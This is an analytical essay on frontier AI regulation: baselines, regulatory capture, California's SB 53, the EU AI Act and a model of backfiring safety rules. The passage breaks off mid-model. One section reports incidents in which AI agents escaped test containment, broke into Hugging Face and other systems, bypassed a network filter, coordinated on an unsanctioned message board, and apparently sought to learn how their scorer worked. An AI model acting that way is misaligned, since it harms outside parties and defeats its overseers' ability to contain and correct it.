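# When Government Intervention in Frontier AI Development Makes Outcomes Worse Than the Default

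## What counts as intervention, and what would happen without it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and plan a laboratory procedure, whereas older systems each did one such job. A few companies build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. Which models count as frontier changes as more capable ones are released, but lawmakers need a fixed definition. Several have used a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP.

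Governments have acted on frontier AI for only a few years, and the United States has already reversed itself once. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More rules are likely, and while some could reduce the risks of frontier AI, others could leave the world worse off than if governments had taken no further action.

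An intervention is a new law, executive order, treaty or state-run programme that changes how companies or states develop or release frontier AI. The default, or baseline, is what would happen without that particular intervention. Once adopted, an intervention becomes part of the default for judging later ones. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad. Anyone assessing the next chip rule must now count this one as part of the default.

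### From disclosure to state control

The instruments differ in how much control they take from a developer. A disclosure duty takes the least, because the company must publish a safety plan or report an accident but may otherwise carry on. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company's safeguards work as it claims. The auditor's finding does not stop a release by itself, though a law can attach consequences to it.

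Under a licensing scheme, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority agrees. The United States has no such scheme, and Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). Under an emergency order scheme, a developer is free to proceed until an official finds a danger and tells it to stop. Bills now before Congress would give the power to issue such orders to the Secretary of Commerce or of Homeland Security.

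Under a ban, neither officials nor companies have discretion, because nobody may build or release the banned system, at least until some condition is met. The most extensive form of intervention is a state-run project, in which a government builds frontier models itself or takes control of the developers that do. This puts the government in the role of the developer, which the other forms of intervention are meant to restrain.

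The order is rough, because an authority that grants every licence within a week burdens a company less than an audit that delays a model for months. Treaties have no fixed place in the order, because they can cover anything from shared incident reports to a ban.

### Why the default is a forecast

To judge a proposed law fairly, we have to guess what courts, companies and governments would do over the same years if it failed. Comparing the law with the present day leaves out the changes that would happen without it.

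Courts would still apply existing statutes. The June order told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). But the main federal computer-crime statute punishes intentional access without authorisation, and when an agent (an AI system that acts by itself over many steps) breaks into a network that nobody told it to attack, a prosecutor may struggle to show who intended the break-in.

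Market pressure can make AI companies more careful or less careful. A customer who fears that an agent will damage somebody else's systems has a reason to choose a careful supplier, but a company that delays a model for further tests may lose the sale to a rival that doesn't. No general argument shows which effect is stronger, and the answer may well differ between a bank buying software and a student choosing a chatbot.

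Forecasts of what would happen without an intervention most easily leave out later government action. Suppose Congress rejects a modest audit law in 2027, a serious accident follows in 2028, and Congress then passes a much harsher law within weeks. That harsher law is part of the default against which the modest one should be judged. The default also includes any later repeal of what an earlier government built, such as Trump's repeal of Biden's order. Part of Biden's approach survived that repeal. His White House had secured voluntary testing commitments from the leading developers in 2023, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) interprets the voluntary framework in Trump's June order as a continuation of that approach. Analysts can defend more than one baseline for the same proposal, and their choice sometimes determines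 whether the proposal looks better or worse than the default.

### The default at the end of 2026

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenue over $500 million whose models exceed the 10^26 threshold. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its main duties begin only on 1 January 2027. Neither law makes developers wait for permission. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315.

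It is uncertain how long the state laws will last in this form. In December 2025, Trump signed an order on federal preemption of state AI laws (federal law displacing state law on the same subject). Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) treats it as the companion to the June order. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That suit concerns a different kind of statute, so it is weak evidence about SB 53. But the elections strengthened the states that want to regulate. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governorships and six more states where Democrats took full control.

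The European Union has gone further than any American state. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which comes close to an emergency order there.

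Washington has relied on voluntary arrangements. The June order asked agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a model. In the first week of August, the White House met the leading companies to try to end confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the public cannot read the outcome. Anyone trying to forecast the default therefore cannot see part of it.

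The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is public. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
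2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two signatories could both keep their word and have audits of very different depth. Still, these companies have already promised audits, so a new law requiring them would add only the difference between a compulsory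 audit and a promised one.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, with vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so its report to the president should arrive around 12 February 2027. The charter covers AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the possible downsides of excessive regulation, and whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). No new laws or rules came up at the first meeting.

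The Force has nonetheless begun to behave a little like a regulator. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. One vice chair is building a system through which laboratories can give early warning of hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Clayton said that enforcement against wrongdoing would run through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate its AI cases, but *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) holds that its effect remains to be seen. Both groups work under existing law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat,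 objected that the Force has no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. The lack of that authority also means that the next president could dissolve the Force.

Congress is the least predictable part. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House against 173, and 56 in the Senate against 44. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to push lawmakers towards light-touch rules. That seems right for anything that only Democrats support, but some Republicans have shown interest in working with them. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce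 Committee, has said that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, and more than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Hearings and subpoenas need no presidential signature, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new majorities to use them to examine the laboratories' testing and release decisions.

A reasonable forecast for the next two years is that the law will require disclosure, developers will undergo audits only voluntarily, and only European authorities will have the power to withdraw models. A US federal statute is possible, most likely one that some Republicans will vote for and Trump will sign.

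### What the default has already cost

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The break-in began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and it involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI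 had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked.

OpenAI had set these models to hack, so the episode is poor evidence that agents attack strangers unprompted. It is much better evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own test and that the victim noticed the break-in first. Existing law fits the case badly, since California's definition of a critical safety incident is based largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk and may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

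The Hugging Face case was one of several. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other parties' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino).

The companies also stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause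 all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the same pause to summer episodes in which agents had probed US government sites. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

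No statute required these pauses, and the companies lost time in a race by making them, which counts in favour of the default. But every pause followed an incident, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. The filter failure came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

### The test

An intervention is worse than the default if expected outcomes are worse with it than without it. "Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability.

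The test is harder to fail than critics of regulation sometimes assume, and harder to pass than its supporters do. A clumsy and expensive rule passes if the default is bad enough. A careful rule fails if it drives the work to a less careful developer. The break-in at Hugging Face counts for a proposal only so far as the proposal would have made such an event less likely or less harmful. An intervention can fail in these ways:

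- Companies shape the rules or their enforcement to serve themselves at the public's expense, which economists call regulatory capture.
- A safety rule backfires, because developers respond to it in ways that leave safety lower than before.
- The rule aims at the wrong thing, such as a compute threshold that no longer tracks danger, or goes out of date while companies still have to obey it.
- Officials use broad powers without published standards, so that favour or pressure decides who may release a model.
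- Development moves to places or actors that the rule does not reach.
- Unused chips and methods pile up during a pause, and capabilities jump when it ends.
- A ban or treaty drives some developers into covert projects, hidden from the authority or treaty partners entitled to know of them.
- A government runs the frontier programme itself, in secret, and escapes the outside checks that private companies face.

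## How companies shape the rules that bind them

Through regulatory capture, companies may get rules too weak to change what they do, or the largest companies may get rules so costly that new rivals cannot afford to obey them. People who warn of capture in AI often mean the costly rules, but most of the evidence so far concerns the weak ones.

### Why an industry tends to win

Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries demand. A government can force people to pay and to obey, which is valuable to anyone who can direct that power. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, write that an industry can use it to get subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hamper substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Stigler thought firms usually prefer entry barriers to subsidies,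 because every newcomer takes a share of a subsidy.

Voters far outnumber companies but have little reason to follow the details of regulation. Suppose that weakening a safety rule would save five companies $100 million a year each and cost 300 million people $2 a year each in expected harm. The public would lose $600 million a year and the companies would gain $500 million, so the change would do more harm than good. But hardly anyone will spend an evening reading a draft law to save $2, while each company stands to gain enough to justify paying a permanent staff of lobbyists.

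Stigler's evidence for this was thin. He found, for example, that American states with short railway hauls had stricter limits on truck weights, and inferred that railways had got the limits passed against a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. The theory also fits badly with the following decade or so, when the federal government deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

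Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, added the problem of information. In their model, Congress cannot see an industry's costs, so it relies on an agency to find them out. If the agency learns that costs are low but doesn't report it, Congress keeps overpaying the firm. The firm would pay up to the amount of the overpayment for the agency's silence, perhaps by offering a well-paid job later. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation, and they measure the inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. The remedy in the model is to reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence.

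In frontier AI, the fact a company hides is more likely to be a failed safety test than a production cost. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that favour capture, and frontier AI has all of them: fast innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources. But this argument only covers problems the company knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. A regulator that relied on OpenAI for information would have been just as ignorant during that week, even without capture.

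### What counts as proof

Almost any rule can plausibly be blamed on capture, since every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists often offer nothing beyond a plausible story. Under their own definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Showing capture therefore requires evidence both that the public lost and that a company worked to bring about that loss. Failed lobbying does not meet the definition, nor does a bad law that legislators wrote without the industry's help.

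The loss to the public is hard to establish when people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes Congress has passed. Capture then means that policy serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. This definition works well for an agency that applies an existing law, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where most lobbying is about what the law should say.

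In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter write the problem as an inequality. Let *B* be a rule's benefits, *K* its costs and *C* the loss that capture causes. Let *η* be the bar that the rule has to clear to be preferable to the alternative. Without capture, the rule is worth having if

*B* − *K* ≥ *η*.

Capture is "strong" if it makes the rule worth less than the alternative, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and "weak" otherwise. If a rule has benefits (*B*) of $10 billion a year and costs (*K*) of $4 billion, and the alternative (*η*) is worth $1 billion, companies could destroy up to $5 billion of the rule's annual value (*C*) before scrapping it became the better choice.

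If *η* is the value of the default, strong capture makes an intervention worse than the default, but weak capture does not. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulation suffers from weak capture or none. Their judgement concerns older American agencies, and nobody has yet been able to test it on frontier AI.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Many of the costs of obeying a rule do not grow with company size. A developer needs lawyers, a compliance officer and an audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table shows invented figures for two developers that each earned a 15% profit before the rule and now pay $10 million a year to comply.

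| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $3 billion | $7.5 million |
| Cost of complying | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Result after the rule | $2.99 billion profit | $2.5 million loss |

The small developer has to raise prices, find investors willing to cover the loss, or close. Relative to revenue, the rule costs it 400 times as much as it costs the large developer, but the large developer doesn't necessarily gain. Suppose the small one closes and half of its customers move to the large one. The large developer then earns another $25 million in revenue and, at the same margin, $3.75 million in profit, which is less than the $10 million the rule costs it. It gains from the rule only if at least three such rivals close, or if the one that closes would have grown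 into a serious competitor. The second is the more realistic motive in AI, where a small laboratory can become a large one within a few years.

Lawmakers can remove much of this effect by exempting small companies. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not apply to the small developer in the table. A developer just above that threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on the same compliance work. However, the exemption also covers a small company with a dangerous model.

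The best evidence that broad rules can reduce the number of products in a market comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to exit, and that half as many new apps entered in the quarters after it took effect. Their model of the market implies that, in the long run, consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps, because nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will become popular. The estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it doesn't show that the law did harm on balance.

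*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside firms that supply more than 27,000 leading websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the sites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for European users, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers.

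Google and Facebook's gain in market share does not show that they captured the law. American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken it during the European Parliament's debate. A website that wants to cut its legal risk drops the suppliers it needs least, which tend to be the small ones, whatever lawmakers or large suppliers intended. Moss and Carpenter point out that large firms can gain from regulation without capturing it. In their example, the American radio regulator refused to widen the broadcast band in 1927. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and the makers of radio sets, though later writers took it for a favour to established broadcasters.

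The GDPR figures are also a poor guide to the effects of frontier AI law. The GDPR applies to companies of every size, while SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of developers who spend heavily on training. If a single training run costs $1 billion, the $10 million in the table adds 1% to the cost. The GDPR evidence is more relevant to rules that cover every developer, or every business that uses a model.

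### Rules too weak to bind

In the simplest case, a weak rule costs little and changes nothing, because companies carry on as they would have without it. But a weak rule leaves the world worse off than the default if it displaces something stronger. A federal disclosure law could override stricter state laws. A certificate could protect a developer in court against people its model has harmed. A law passed with much publicity may use up the political will that would have produced a better one later.

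AI policy experts seem to worry more that companies will weaken regulation than that they will use it to keep competitors out. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

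| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions policymakers discuss. A company can do it by arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by publishing a safety policy that legislators then take as their starting point. Advocacy is ordinary lobbying, including dinners and private meetings. In academic capture, companies give researchers grants, advisory posts and access to computing power. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind because, as one former congressional staffer said, companies can support researchers who already agree with them.

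Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers weren't trying to do this because they had not yet turned their models into successful products. The leading developers now sell their models on a large scale, so that reason no longer applies. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry matter little compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs, which is still a good argument.

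Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying that it was. They also did not choose their sample at random. The counts show which channels a group of informed outsiders noticed in early 2024, but not how much any channel changed a law.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a more alarming conclusion and call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article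 separately and labelled the mechanisms they saw. At first, their labels matched exactly on 21 articles, overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on.

The final count was 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. How often capture appears evidently depends a great deal on who picks the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

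Many of the 27 mechanisms would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily shaped a regulation in its favor. "Government adopting industry framing" counts as a mechanism even if ministers hold that view for reasons of their own. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and that their results do not show effects on regulation. Their list is a useful guide to where investigators should look, but the 249 instances don't support the claim of an emergency.

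### Lobbying in Brussels

Companies' influence is easier to see in the EU's AI Act, because the drafts, the lobbying and the final text are all partly on record. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had privately urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high-risk". The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a company can favour one rule and oppose another. But they fit what Wei and colleagues say about many companies, which is that they support regulation much more in public than in private.

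Smaller companies lobbied as well. The French developer Mistral was helped by Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, who argued for a provision that would have spared it from the Act's requirements. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently named him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. Another interviewee described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Yet another interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

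The companies got part of what they wanted. The Act exempts most open-source models from its documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting the makers of such models regulate themselves, but the final text imposes binding duties. If this was capture, it was weak capture. The law is probably less protective than it would have been without the lobbying, but more protective than no law.

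The code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, is harder to judge. Birhane and colleagues repeat critics' charge that successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Companies took part in the drafting, so they had a chance to push for this. But the drafters also heard from academics and civil society, and may have had other reasons for changes that companies liked. The industry would presumably have accepted rules it had written itself, but when the final version appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it.

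### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, the industry's opponents got a strong bill through the legislature and then accepted a weaker law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

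Legislators made several of the changes to the bill that Anthropic had asked for. They dropped a planned regulatory body and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta continued to oppose it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

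Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires companies to publish safety information and report incidents but does not require outside audits. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

The intent of the companies that opposed SB 1047 is fairly clear, but whether the public lost is disputed. Newsom's stated objection has some force, since training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and a panel of academics he appointed after the veto also favoured starting with transparency. On the other hand, an outside auditor might have spotted weak containment before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 is better than no law, though it may be worse than SB 1047, which the veto had already ruled out. The episode shows how an industry can limit how strict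 regulation becomes without making any law harmful.

The harmful version would look more like SB 813, a California bill of 2025. As introduced, it would have let the state approve private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The federal FRONTIER Act would also create a market for such bodies. Private experts may learn to test models faster than a state agency can. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, a lenient certifier attracts more business. A developer could then gain a legal defence by passing a test it was unlikely to fail, and people harmed by its model would be worse off than under ordinary liability law.

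AB 1405, another California bill from the same session, addresses part of this problem. It would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would collect reports of auditor misconduct. Developers could still look for a lenient auditor, but later clients and courts would at least have a record of any reported misconduct.

### Money in elections

Companies can also try to influence who gets elected. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they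 do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in pledges and favors a single national standard over separate state laws. The first opponent it named was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs.

Spending of this kind can work without defeating anyone. A legislator who sees a colleague targeted may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. Because a bill that is never introduced leaves no record, the effect on the rules is very hard to measure.

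AI companies do not all fund the same side, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sam Peltzman anticipated this kind of division in 1976, when he extended Stigler's theory to a regulator who wants support from several groups at once and therefore gives none of them everything, as Carrigan and Coglianese describe. Money buys less influence when companies disagree and voters are paying attention, and the midterm exit poll suggests that many voters now care about AI and data centres.

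### When companies ask for regulation

Critics of the leading laboratories often say that their warnings about dangerous AI are a business strategy, and that a laboratory asks for licences or a slowdown because it is ahead and wants to stay there. The suspicion is reasonable. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this kind of motive in 1983 when he observed that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they sold more.

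People who warn of regulatory capture have interests too. A company that wants no regulation can claim that every proposal favours its larger rivals, which some writers call "reverse regulatory capture". Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. They also point to Adler (2021), which found that talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire industry. Companies with open models or few safety staff would bear real costs under a frontier law, so their warnings deserve the same scrutiny as the laboratories' appeals.

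The terms of a proposal are more informative than guesses about motives. A leading company that wanted protection from competition would favour costs that fall on every developer, no exemption for small ones, and licences that existing companies receive automatically. It might also favour rules that bind its customers instead of itself. SB 53's heavier duties fall on companies like Anthropic and spare newcomers, so Anthropic's endorsement is poor evidence of a plan to shut out small rivals.

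A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they would then spend little on compliance while competitors had to catch up. Several leading developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Complying with the law took these developers little extra work, and it prevented their large rivals from ceasing to publish. The public may still benefit, because the law keeps developers from gradually becoming more secretive.

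A company's motives for supporting a slowdown are harder to judge. A general slowdown preserves the leader's position if it binds every competitor, but the leader loses its advantage if a rival can ignore it. A company in second place would gain most from a rule that bound only the leader. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence of sincerity than anything it asks of others, so the pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 count somewhat in their favour, even though each came only after an incident.

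A company's motive for supporting a rule reveals less about the rule's effects than either side supposes, because a rule wanted for selfish reasons can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe and a sincere proposal can still leave three firms in control of the market. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) argues similarly about Stigler's theory that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it addresses, but that selfish influence doesn't make it so in every case.

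### What would reduce capture

The most direct remedy is for governments to employ people who can test models. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this narrows the information gap that makes silence valuable. Wei and colleagues recommend building such expertise in government and civil society, and mention fully funding NIST, the federal standards institute. However, some of the technical staff in Congress have been on industry-funded fellowships, and the staffer quoted above said that more technical expertise makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because experts recognise bad ideas, or because they have absorbed the industry's outlook, which scholars call cultural capture. Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture.

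Governments that hire from the laboratories also risk a revolving door, in which officials are tempted to please a company they may later work for. Strict limits on later employment reduce that temptation, but they shrink the pool of people willing to take a government salary. Better pay would ease the problem more than stricter limits, though it would cost the government more.

Independent funding matters most for those who check companies' claims. Academics who study large models often depend on developers for computing power, and auditors depend on them for fees. Public computing facilities would help the academics. For auditors, a government could charge every covered developer a fee, pool the money and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still pay but could no longer reward auditors for leniency. This arrangement looks like the most valuable safeguard for a scheme like SB 813,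 and it would be fairly cheap. Its weakness is that developers would then lobby whoever assigns the auditors.

Requiring disclosure of meetings and donations is popular but probably has limited effect. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone could curb industry influence, and one expected a duty to disclose meetings to be only slightly effective. Voters can learn who met whom, but a voter with $2 at stake still has little reason to look.

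Moss and Carpenter describe several defences that American agencies already use, such as public comment on draft rules, court review, and officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. One of their book's newer proposals suits AI especially well. The White House office that reviews federal regulations mostly examines rules that agencies propose, and the book suggests that it also examine decisions not to act. If companies succeed mainly by preventing rules, a review limited to proposed rules will miss their influence.

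## Models in which safety rules reduce safety

A safety rule can lower safety even if no company helped write it. Many products built on frontier models come from businesses other than the model's developer, such as a firm that turns a general model into a medical chatbot. If the law makes that firm responsible for safety, the developer may do less safety work itself. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled this possibility as a game simple enough to solve by hand.

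### A developer and a specialist

A general developer moves first and brings its model to a safety level *β*₀. A specialist, which adapts the model to one use, then raises the level to *β*₁ or leaves it alone. Customers pay *r* for each unit of safety in the finished product. The companies agree beforehand that the developer keeps a share *δ* of the revenue. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount it adds:

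Developer's payoff = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, the finished product, or both. Neither company can evade a floor, but either can withdraw, in which case both get nothing. Laufer and colleagues say that regulation backfires if a floor makes the finished product less safe than it would have been without any floor.

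When *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each extra unit of safety brings the specialist 0.5 in revenue but costs more than the last. The specialist therefore stops after adding 0.25, whatever the developer did before. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

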